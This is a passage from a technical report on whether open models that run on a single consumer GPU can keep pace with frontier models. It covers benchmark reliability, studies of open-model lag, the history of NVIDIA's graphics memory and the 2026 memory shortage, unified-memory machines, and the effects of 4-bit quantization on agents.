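| SuperGPQA | 65.6 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 70.6 |
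| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.3 | 28.7 | 24.0 | 30.8 |
| SimpleVQA | 56.0 | 67.1 | 56.1 | 65.7 |

The first five rows are agentic benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, and Terminal-Bench has models carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The other four rows are knowledge benchmarks, including SimpleVQA, which asks factual questions about images.

The newer model stores 14.7 times fewer parameters (397 / 27) than the one it beats. That is 3.9 halvings in about two months, or one every 16 days. At that rate, a model with about 40,000 parameters would match the 397B model within a year, which is absurd, so something other than the general rate of progress must account for most of the ratio.

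One reason is that only 17B of the larger model's parameters are active. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent dense model's size as the geometric mean of total and active parameters, which is about 82B here. By that estimate, the 27B model overcame a threefold difference in size, or 1.6 halvings. That is still one halving every five to six weeks, much faster than the densing law.

The older 27B model, from the same February generation as the 397B model, was already within 1.2 points of it on SWE-bench Verified and slightly ahead of it on SWE-bench Pro. Extra size made almost no difference to scores on these two tests at the time, so the ratio of 14.7 mostly reflects how weakly the scores depend on size.

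Terminal-Bench is better evidence of real progress because larger models in the February generation scored higher on it. The 27B and 397B models scored 41.6 and 52.5, and Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B*, another model card, lists a 122B model at 49.4. Two months later, the new 27B model scored 59.3, higher than all three.

Knowledge scores barely changed over the same two months. Between the two 27B models, MMLU-Pro rose by 0.1 points, SuperGPQA by 0.4 and SimpleVQA by 0.1, while Humanity's Last Exam fell by 0.3. The densing law predicts a density gain of about 50% over two months, but no single density describes these models, because they improved very much on terminal tasks and almost not at all on knowledge.

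The 397B model also still leads on knowledge, scoring 4.4 points higher than the newer 27B model on SuperGPQA, 4.7 higher on Humanity's Last Exam and 11 higher on SimpleVQA. The two are closer on competition mathematics, where the 27B model is slightly ahead on one of the five tests and behind on the rest. An agent can look up many of the facts it needs, which may be why weaker knowledge hurts the 27B model so little on coding tasks. The larger model should keep more of an advantage on work where the model has to know that a fact exists before it can search for it.

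The most likely explanation for the split is that Alibaba trained the newer model much more heavily on agentic work. Poolside, an American developer of coding models, describes a similar approach. According to The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model*, the company says it concentrated on verification, persistence and not declaring success too early. Its earlier models sometimes abandoned an approach two steps before it would have worked. Poolside reports that Laguna S 2.1, with 118B total and 8B active parameters, scores 40.4% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, where some open models with over a trillion parameters score below 10%.

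At 4 bits, Laguna's weights take 59 GB, too much for a 32 GB card, but its better habits don't seem to require a model that large, so similar gains could reach home models quickly. These gains could also run out, because a model that already checks its work and keeps trying has less to gain from further training in those habits. Frontier developers can also train their own models this way, and the lag would then stay the same.

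Laguna's DeepSWE score also depends on long reasoning, which is slow on a consumer GPU. The score drops from 40.4% to 16.5% when thinking mode is off.

### How far to trust the coding scores

SWE-bench Verified, the most widely quoted agentic benchmark, is a poor basis for comparing these models. The new 27B model's one-point lead over the 397B model amounts to five of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the sampling error on each score is nearly two points.

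Repeated measurements differ by more than that lead. Qwen3.5-27B scored 72.4 on its original card and 75.0 on the Qwen3.6 card. The 397B model's score fell from 76.4 in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* to 76.2. A changed harness could explain the shifts. The gap between the two February models was 4 points in the earlier scores and is 1.2 in the later ones.

The benchmark also has serious flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly without having seen the expected answers might score only about 84%. The scores in the table run from 75 to 81, so the better models have little room to score higher, and a small model will seem closer to the frontier than it is.

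OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It is hard to say whether this favours larger models, which memorise more, or newer ones, which have had more chances to train on leaked solutions. Either way, a score of 77 is evidence that a home model can fix many ordinary bugs in well-known repositories, but not that it is better than a model 15 times its size or nearly as good as Claude Opus 4.5.

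The harness also matters. Alibaba ran the SWE-bench tests in its own internal harness, and it corrected some SWE-bench Pro tasks that it considered faulty before testing all the models on them. In that harness, Google's Gemma4-31B scored 52.0 on SWE-bench Verified, 23 points below Qwen3.5-27B. On Terminal-Bench, which Alibaba ran with the public Terminus-2 harness, Gemma scored slightly higher than Qwen, at 42.9 against 41.6. The two models are also within a point of each other on MMLU-Pro. Qwen could be better at repairing repositories, or Alibaba's internal harness could suit Qwen models.

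Alibaba's Hugging Face card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives Gemma4-26B-A4B an even lower score, 17.4 on SWE-bench Verified. Models of 26B to 35B parameters therefore range from 17 to 77 on the same test, all by Alibaba's measurements. At this size, training and harness matter far more than a few billion parameters, so a density calculated from question benchmarks is a poor guide to agentic performance.

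The Terminal-Bench result looks more trustworthy because Alibaba used a public harness and averaged five runs. The new 27B model tied with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. Taken at face value, that lag is shorter than any Epoch AI found on its four measures. But Alibaba chose the settings and ran the test, and the tasks are public, so developers can train on similar ones.

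Alibaba also allowed three hours per task and a context of 256,000 tokens, which is generous by home standards. In *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, Tom's Hardware ran a newer Qwen model of the same size on a consumer card. The 4-bit weights took about 17 GB, and llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, accepted the full context of about 262,000 tokens. But at long contexts the first token took roughly 30 minutes to appear, a sixth of Alibaba's time limit. The testers blamed the software, so this could improve without new hardware. For now, a benchmark score is closer to an upper limit on what a home user gets.

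An independent test of a new small model gives another reason for caution. *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini, a 26B mixture-of-experts model, beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. The first independent test of real coding work ranked it lower, because it read the code but didn't edit any files. One test reported on a technology blog is weak evidence, but question benchmarks cannot detect this kind of failure, which would make the model useless as an agent however well it understood the code.

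A stronger test would use repository problems that appeared after the models finished training. One independent group would need to run the small and frontier models in the same harness, with the small models quantized to 4 bits.

### Open models of any size

Researchers have studied the lag of open-weight models of all sizes more thoroughly than the lag of those that fit on a consumer GPU. Their figures can't show how far the consumer-GPU models trail, but they can show whether the lag is larger on agentic tasks.

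| Study | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | about 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
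| Epoch AI | Cyber ECI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | about 7 months |

Epoch AI's general figure of a four-month lag is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, the researchers took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient because wide error bars make it easier for an open model to count as matching a closed one. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

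Cyber tasks are a useful agentic comparison because breaking into a system usually takes many steps with tools. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3, the leading open model in its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. That lag is two to three months longer than the general figure. But if the cyber figure comes from comparing scores directly, it should be compared with the stricter six-month figure, and the difference nearly disappears.

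Lyptus Research measured models' cyber capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with about a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that, in the study of 291 tasks, the best models' time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. At any given time, the best open models could therefore handle cyber tasks about half as long as those the best closed models could handle.

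The amount of text a model may process made a larger difference than that. Raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the measured rate. An RTX 5090 running a 27B model would need at least 23 hours to generate ten million tokens. The model only reads some of the tokens in such a budget, which is faster than generating them, but a home user will often have to accept the smaller budget and a shorter time horizon.

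Government tests also find that open models lag closed ones, but they don't establish the size of the lag. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measured lags of up to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

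### Agentic tasks or private tests

The longer lags on cyber tasks may have little to do with tools and long sequences of steps. *How far behind are open models?* compares when the first closed model and the first open model passed each score on 17 benchmarks. Open models reached the same scores 4 to 6 months later on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months later on private ones, whose questions developers can't download. Reasoning tests showed the largest lag of any type, but all three were private, so the type of task may not have been the cause. Epoch AI's furniture test raises the same doubt, because it tests reasoning about photographs and is not an agentic task, yet its lag is as long as the one for cyber tasks.

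The private results have problems too. Researchers who run private tests often send open models to outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and faulty hosting can lower the scores without anyone noticing. Some developers of closed models have also had partial access to supposedly private questions. Both problems would make the lag look longer than it is. However, the analysis speculates that the lag may be even longer in real work than on private tests, because the large closed developers have more customers to learn from.

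Two of the 17 benchmarks are agentic in the sense used here, and they differ in quality. Terminal-Bench collects results that developers and others submit, with different harnesses. METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons on software tasks, runs all its tests itself. According to a reader's comment on the analysis, METR's latest result for a Chinese model was a time horizon of 58 minutes for Kimi K2 in November 2025, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. That lag is longer than the general one, but it is based on one model, and METR also relies on outside hosting for open models.

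The studies also disagree about the direction of the trend. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds that the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The index yaroslavvb uses includes Terminal-Bench along with question benchmarks, so its short lag is some evidence against a large agentic penalty, at least on public tests. These findings do not support a forecast that the lag will keep shrinking.

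The agentic lag is more likely than not longer than the general lag, probably by no more than three months for open models of any size. Confidence in this estimate should be low because most of the independent agentic results concern cyber tasks, where open developers may have invested less, and because the difference depends heavily on the rule used to decide when a model has caught up. Alibaba's Terminal-Bench result for its 27B model is also evidence against a longer agentic lag.

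The size of any agentic penalty for models on a single consumer GPU is mostly guesswork. Open models of any size lag about four months further behind on private tests. If the same is true of home models, the lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured becomes 10 to 16 months on tasks that developers haven't tuned for. The increase could be larger, since small models' scores are more likely to come partly from tuning.

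## The record of consumer GPU memory, 2017 to 2026

The home models in these comparisons need a card with 24 to 32 GB of memory, and NVIDIA has put that much on only a few gaming cards. The memory on its top gaming card increased from 11 GB in 2017 to 32 GB in 2025.

| Card | Launch | Memory | Launch price | Price per GB | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | 11 GB | $699 | $64 | 484 GB/s |
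| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 11 GB | $999 | $91 | 616 GB/s |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 24 GB | $1,499 | $62 | 936 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 24 GB | $1,599 | $67 | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $62 | 1,792 GB/s |

The increase from 11 to 32 GB over 7.9 years is log₂(32/11) = 1.54 doublings, or one every 5.1 years. At the densing law's rate, capability density doubles 1.54 times in about five and a half months.

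Four of the five cards cost between $62 and $67 per GB at launch. Buyers of the top card got more memory mainly because they paid more. US consumer prices rose about 30% over those eight years, so a gigabyte became about a quarter cheaper after inflation.

The doubling time depends heavily on the dates chosen:

| From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | RTX 3090 | 3.1 years |
| GTX 1080 Ti | RTX 5090 | 5.1 years |
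| GTX 1080 Ti | December 2026 | 6.3 years |
| RTX 3090 | RTX 5090 | 10.5 years |
| RTX 3090 | December 2026 | about 15 years |

Memory rose only twice in this period, so measured growth is fast if the window starts just before the 2020 jump and very slow if it starts just after. The 2020 jump was also smaller than it looks, because NVIDIA had sold a 24 GB card, the Titan RTX, for $2,499 since December 2018, and the RTX 3090 largely replaced it. If the Titan counts as a consumer card, the most memory a home user could buy on one card has grown by a third in eight years. A five-year doubling time is therefore optimistic for a projection that starts now.

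### What most people own

Most home users have far less than 32 GB of graphics memory. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, surveys its users' hardware every month. In November 2026, 35.0% of systems had 8 GB, 20.8% had 12 GB, 17.1% had 16 GB and 2.3% had 24 GB, according to ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). The most common card was the RTX 5070, which has 12 GB. In October it had tied for first place with the five-year-old RTX 3060, also a 12 GB card, according to Schroth's *November Steam Survey* (2026).

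The memory shares are less reliable than the card ranking. In one month, the share with 8 GB rose by 8.1 points and the share with 16 GB fell by 9.3 points. Steam's way of counting probably changed, because players can't have replaced that many cards that quickly. ITHome instead attributes the shift to the spread of new mainstream cards.

The 16 GB share in Steam's hardware survey had looked too high for some time. It was 6.8% in August 2025 and had almost quadrupled by July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026). HotHardware's *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* notes that the most common cards in the same survey had 8 or 12 GB, and suggests that Steam was counting system memory that integrated graphics chips can borrow. Valve, which runs Steam, admitted to misreporting memory on some cards, according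 to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026). It also began to report whichever graphics chip in a computer had the most memory, which could explain the high share. Windows usually lets integrated graphics borrow up to half of the system memory, so a computer with an 8 GB card and 32 GB of system memory could have appeared as a 16 GB system.

The latest figures are close to those from November 2025, when UNIAN's *У Steam розкрили найпопулярніші збірки ПК серед геймерів у 2025 році* (2025) gave 33.4% for 8 GB and 19.2% for 12 GB. If both surveys are accurate, the amount of GPU memory people own hardly changed in a year.

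These differences determine which models people can run as agents at home. Suppose the software overhead takes 2 GiB and the KV cache another 2 GiB, enough for about 32,000 tokens in a design like Qwen3.6-27B. An 8 GB card then has room for a model of about 7B parameters at 4 bits, and a 12 GB card for one of about 14B. Qwen3.6-27B doesn't fit on a 16 GB card, because its weights and the overhead alone exceed the card's memory. It fits on a 24 GB card, with room for about 110,000 tokens of context.

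### Why memory grows slowly

A card's memory capacity is its number of memory chips times the capacity of each chip. Each chip normally has a 32-bit connection to the graphics processor, so the width of the memory bus (all of these connections together) limits the number of chips. The RTX 5080 has a 256-bit bus and eight 2 GB chips, for a total of 16 GB. The RTX 5090 has a 512-bit bus and sixteen 2 GB chips, for a total of 32 GB.

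Memory makers increase chip capacity slowly. The GTX 1080 Ti used eleven 1 GB chips. Memory has grown 2.9-fold since then, with a factor of 2 from larger chips and a factor of 1.45 from more chips. Chips of 3 GB now exist, but *RAM shortages could derail Nvidia's RTX 50 Super series launch plans* (Sims, 2025) notes that they were not available when the RTX 50 series launched.

A wider bus takes up more of the processor's edge, complicates the circuit board and uses more power. The RTX 5090's bus is already as wide as any NVIDIA has used on a gaming card. Manufacturers can also add memory by putting chips on both sides of the board, with two sharing each connection. NVIDIA did this on the RTX 3090, which has 24 1 GB chips on a 384-bit bus. The RTX 4090 has the same bus width but uses twelve 2 GB chips on one side. The larger chips made the RTX 4090 simpler to build but left its total memory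 at 24 GB, which explains the standstill between 2020 and 2022.

NVIDIA could still sell a home card with much more memory. The RTX Pro 6000, a professional card with 96 GB, uses the same processor design as the RTX 5090 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*). It has 3 GB memory chips on both sides of the board and three times the memory of the RTX 5090. Gaming card memory grew by slightly less than a factor of three from 2017 to 2025.

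Before the shortage, the cost of memory chips was probably a minor reason for the difference. NVIDIA sells the RTX 5060 Ti with 8 or 16 GB, and at launch the larger version cost only $49 more, or about $6 per GB. At that price, giving the RTX 5090 the professional card's extra 64 GB would add about $400. A card with that much memory would also need a more expensive design. But companies pay thousands of dollars more for professional cards, and many would buy the gaming version instead if it had the same memory.

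Gamers also have little need for very large memories. Engadget's *How much VRAM should you look for in a graphics card* recommends 12 GB for most games at medium-high resolution and at least 16 GB for 4K. A manufacturer that wants to protect sales of its professional cards can therefore limit the memory on its consumer cards without losing many gaming customers.

### The 2026 shortage

AI data centres use large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which earns manufacturers more than ordinary memory does. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron moved most of their production capacity to it, and the supply of other kinds fell. *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites figures from the market research firm TrendForce for contract prices, which large buyers agree with memory makers. These prices rose by a record 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce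 forecast another 58 to 63% for the second. If the forecast was right, prices roughly tripled in half a year.

NVIDIA seems to have responded by making more cards with little memory. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply* (2026) cites a forum post claiming that two 8 GB cards and the 12 GB RTX 5070 would make up about 75% of RTX 50 series supply in the first quarter. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. The card maker ASUS said that the 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti had effectively reached end of life, then withdrew the statement and blamed memory supply for the card's scarcity. Engadget cites a report that NVIDIA cut production of the RTX 5070 Ti and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti in favour of 8 GB models.

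Prices are better documented. In November 2025, buyers could still find the three main 16 GB cards slightly below their launch prices. By early 2026, the cheapest RTX 5080 had gone from $990 to $1,268, while the 12 GB RTX 5070 still sold at its launch price, according to PC Gamer's *If you've been saving up to buy a new 16 GB graphics* (2026). Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* recorded these US prices:

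| Card | Memory | Launch price | Later in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $448 | 50% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $380 | $500 | 32% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $761 | 77% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,119 | 49% |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,549 | 55% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $4,999 | 150% |

The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti show the effect of memory most clearly because they differ in little else. The extra 8 GB cost $49 at launch and $261 later. Memory doesn't explain all the price increases in the table. The price of the 8 GB RTX 5060 rose as much in percentage terms as that of the 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti, and the RTX 5090's rose by $3,000, far more than its memory chips could account for. Buyers who want the RTX 5090 for AI work probably pushed up its price too.

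### The missing 24 GB card and the scarce 32 GB one

The shortage also seems to have stopped the cheaper 24 GB card that home users were waiting for. Leaks in 2025 described a "Super" version of the RTX 50 series that would use 3 GB chips. Sims lists 18 GB for the RTX 5070 Super and 24 GB for the RTX 5070 Ti Super and RTX 5080 Super. The cards were expected in the first half of 2026 but did not appear. In July, Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs Reportedly Reach Partners*, described them as ready but on hold, and reported a price of $60 to $70 for a 3 GB chip, against about $20 for a 2 GB chip. At those prices, the eight chips in an RTX 5080 would cost NVIDIA $480 to $560 instead of $160, which is at least $320 more for an extra 8 GB on a card that launched at $999.

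Reports then suggested a January 2027 launch, but in November NVIDIA reportedly cancelled the 24 GB RTX 5080 because of memory costs. *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080* (Lilly, 2026) adds that NVIDIA would bring back the 16 GB model instead. All of this comes from leaks, since NVIDIA had never announced the card.

The RTX 5090 became hard to buy this autumn. In September, third-party sellers were asking as much as $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. A professional card with the same processor design and more memory, 48 GB, cost $7,000 to $9,000. On 10 October, Lilly reported claims by two leakers that NVIDIA was ending the RTX 5090 and keeping its processors for professional cards. Micro Center, an American computer chain, changed the card's status to "not carried", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center*.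 NVIDIA removed the RTX 5090 and later the RTX 5080 from its online marketplace, but it says it has not discontinued the RTX 5090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia store quietly pulls the RTX 5080 following RTX 5090 removal*.

About a month after the rumours, the RTX 5090 returned to the online shop Newegg. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* gives a lowest price of $6,599, or $206 per GB. This suggests that the card is scarce rather than discontinued. If NVIDIA does discontinue it without releasing a 24 GB card, the RTX 50 gaming cards still in production will have at most 16 GB of memory, less than the RTX 3090 had in 2020. Home users would then depend on second-hand cards to run models of around 27B parameters.

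### The next generation and the length of the shortage

The next generation of GPUs could raise the memory limit, but its release date is uncertain. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* (2026) relays a claim that NVIDIA plans to launch the RTX 60 series in the first half of 2027, earlier than the previously rumoured 2028. The claim comes from a YouTube channel citing an unnamed source, and it doesn't include a memory size.

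If the new top card kept a 512-bit bus and used sixteen 3 GB chips, it would have 48 GB. If it launched in mid-2027, the top card's memory would have doubled in a little under seven years since the RTX 3090. At the chip prices reported in July, that memory alone would cost about $1,000, half the launch price of the RTX 5090. NVIDIA could instead keep the top card at 32 GB and save the larger chips for professional cards, as it does now.

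Forecasts for the end of the shortage range from 2027 to 2030. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which owns a large part of SK hynix, said in June that it would last through 2030. He has an interest in saying so, because customers who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026) cites a forecast by BNK, a financial company, that memory prices will fall sharply in mid-2027. According to Tom's Hardware, the three large memory makers' new factories won't reach volume production before late 2027. A fall in mid-2027 would therefore have to come mostly from weaker demand, for example if technology companies cut their spending on data centres. It seems safer to assume that 32 GB will remain the limit at least until late 2027, and that 32 GB cards will stay expensive.

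### Machines with unified memory

The main way around the limit is a computer with unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop for developers, has 128 GB, as does its newer RTX Spark. AMD's Strix Halo chips support 128 GB, and its newer Gorgon Halo chips support 192 GB, of which the GPU can use up to 160 GB.

A complete machine of this kind can cost less than an RTX 5090 alone. Orders opened in June for AMD's own 128 GB Strix Halo box at $3,999, or $31 per GB. The DGX Spark costs $4,699, or $37 per GB. The shortage affects these machines too. The DGX Spark cost $3,999 until February, and Apple withdrew the 512 GB version of its Mac Studio desktop.

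Unified memory is cheaper per gigabyte partly because it uses slower chips, and memory bandwidth sets the highest speed of a dense model:

highest speed in tokens per second = memory bandwidth in GB/s ÷ size of the weights in GB

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active weights enter the formula. The next table applies the formula at 0.54 bytes per parameter, and its last column is for a model the size of Poolside's Laguna S 2.1.

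| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | 27B dense | 70B dense | 118B, 8B active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 123 | does not fit | does not fit |
| Apple M3 Ultra | up to 256 GB | 819 GB/s | 56 | 22 | 190 |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 19 | 7 | 63 |
| AMD Strix Halo and Gorgon Halo | 128 and 192 GB | 256 GB/s | 18 | 7 | 59 |

Real speeds are lower than the formula's limit. Independent testers measured about 212 GB/s on AMD's graphics processor instead of the theoretical 256, and Tom's Hardware reports low single digits of tokens per second for a dense 70B model on Strix Halo. Some software exceeds the limit by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them in one pass over its weights. Several agents running at once can also share each pass, which raises their combined speed without raising any single agent's speed above the limit.

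The extra capacity is therefore of little use for large dense models. A dense model that filled the memory of any of the five gaming cards could run at 39 to 56 tokens per second, because NVIDIA increased bandwidth along with capacity. One that filled the memory of a DGX Spark could run at about two tokens per second. AMD advertises that Gorgon Halo can run a 300B model, but a dense one would take at least 150 GB and could produce at most 1.7 tokens per second.

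Mixture-of-experts models suit these machines much better than dense models do. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens would need at least 19 minutes with the dense 27B model on AMD's chips, but under six minutes with a model of Laguna's size. People who run agents at home can choose between a small dense model on a fast card and a larger sparse model on a slower machine.

Long contexts reduce the speed further, because the GPU also reads the KV cache for every token the model generates. With 131,072 tokens in context, the cache of Qwen3.6-27B takes 8.6 GB at 16 bits, which raises the data read per token from 14.6 to 23.2 GB. The maximum speed falls from 123 to 77 tokens per second on the RTX 5090 and from 18 to 11 on AMD's chips. The speed of reading new files into the context depends more on computing power, where the RTX 5090 also has a large advantage, with 21,760 processing cores against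 6,144 in the DGX Spark.

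## Experiments on fitting larger models into the same memory

If 32 GB stays the limit for home users, they can run larger models only by using the same memory more efficiently. Developers can store each parameter in fewer bits, shrink the KV cache, or keep part of the model outside the graphics card. Each saving reduces the lag only once, unless developers can repeat it.

### How quantization works

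A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, while the weights of a model differ greatly in size. Quantization handles this by storing each small group of weights as multiples of a shared scale factor. Umans' *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, a post by a company that serves models to programmers, explains one such format, NVFP4, which NVIDIA's current cards can compute with directly. Its available values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. In its simplest form, the procedure for a group of 16 weights is:

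1. Divide the largest weight in the group by 6 to get the scale factor.
2. Divide every weight by the scale factor.
3. Round each result to the nearest available value and store it in 4 bits.
4. Store the scale factor once, in 8 bits.

Multiplying a stored value by the scale factor recovers the approximate weight. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.30, so the scale factor is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 divided by 0.05 is 2.4, which rounds to 2 and is recovered as 0.10. If the group also contained a weight of 3.0, the scale factor would be 0.5, and the weight of 0.12 would become 0.24 and round to zero.

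Small groups limit this damage, because an outlier affects only its own group, but they need more scale factors. In NVFP4 the scale factors add half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits. The older MXFP4 format uses groups of 32 and takes 4.25 bits, but its scale factors can only be powers of two. In an example from NVIDIA that Umans cites, the mean squared rounding error was 0.72 with MXFP4 and 0.08 with NVFP4.

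Keeping parts of a model at higher precision can add a lot to its size. In *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4*, bernhardbrieger used a home computer with an RTX 5090 to shrink Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B from 55.56 to 20.59 GB. The smaller version averages about 5.9 bits per parameter, so it is 2.7 times smaller than the original, rather than the four times smaller it would be if every parameter went from 16 bits to 4.

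Anyone who has the weights can quantize a finished model in this way, which is called post-training quantization. In quantization-aware training, the developer instead rounds the weights during training, so that training can correct for the rounding errors. Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, tested versions of Gemma 3 that Google had trained this way. The 12B model scored 67.07% on MMLU at 4 bits and 67.15% at 16 bits, and the 27B model scored 70.64% at 4 bits and 71.5% at 16 bits.

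Several developers now release their models at about 4 bits. According to *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both store their experts in MXFP4. Umans says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, use quantization-aware training throughout the later stages of training. A home user can't save memory by converting such a model to 4 bits, because it is already released at about that size.

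### What scaling laws predict

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at different precisions to measure the cost of using fewer bits. For models that developers train with rounded weights, they found that lower precision acts like a smaller parameter count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a constant that measures sensitivity to rounding. In a fixed amount of memory, halving P lets N double but makes each parameter less effective. The next table shows the trade-off with γ set to 2.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

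| Bits per weight | Parameters that fit (16 bits = 1) | Effectiveness of each | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 0.70 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.33 | 5.3 |

Going from 16 to 4 bits per weight doubles the number of parameters twice, and the effective number grows by 1.7 doublings. Going from 4 bits to 1 also doubles the parameters twice, but the effective number grows by only 0.7 doublings. The last column cannot exceed 6.4, however few bits each weight takes.

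The exact numbers are not very reliable. Kumar and colleagues checked their formulas on models of up to 1.7B parameters and 26 billion training tokens, and they emphasize the trends more than the constants. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula from Kumar and colleagues fits poorly at low precision for floating-point formats, the family that includes NVFP4 and MXFP4. The diminishing returns are more believable, because a weight with almost no bits carries almost no information.

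Kumar and colleagues have a separate formula for post-training quantization:

extra loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Because a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on training tokens per parameter. They attribute this to longer training packing more information into each weight, which makes errors in the weights more harmful. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes a separate study by Ouyang and colleagues that also found larger or less trained models to be more robust.

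Much of the density trend comes from longer training. Llama-3-8B saw about 2,000 tokens per parameter, though about 20 gives the best result for a given training budget. If longer training makes models harder to compress, home users can't get the full gains from both density and quantization. Kumar and colleagues predict that, beyond some point, more training data makes the quantized model worse.

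### Agents at 4 bits

How much performance a model loses at 4 bits depends heavily on the quantization method. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) tested several methods on the MMLU-Pro and BBH benchmarks. GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, did the least damage. AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs, cut the performance of Gemma3-27B by around 20%. Plain rounding greatly reduced the performance of Qwen3-32B.

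Quantization reduces accuracy more on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested five models on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and found that retrieval got worse as the input got longer. In languages other than English, accuracy fell by up to five times as much as in English. Agents routinely work with contexts of this length, so a small loss on exam questions does not guarantee a small loss on repository repair.

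*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a benchmark score can hide such a loss. The researchers ran each model 456 times at each precision on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer by calling tools. Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% on the telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference well within the noise. But the share of its calls that went to tools it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

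The final score barely changed because τ²-bench allows ten failed calls per task, and the model usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues rescored the same runs with a limit of two failed calls, the gap between the original and 4-bit models grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. The 4-bit model made almost entirely the same kinds of mistakes as the original, but 2.5 times as often. Prompting it to diagnose each error and try again removed the damage from quantization.

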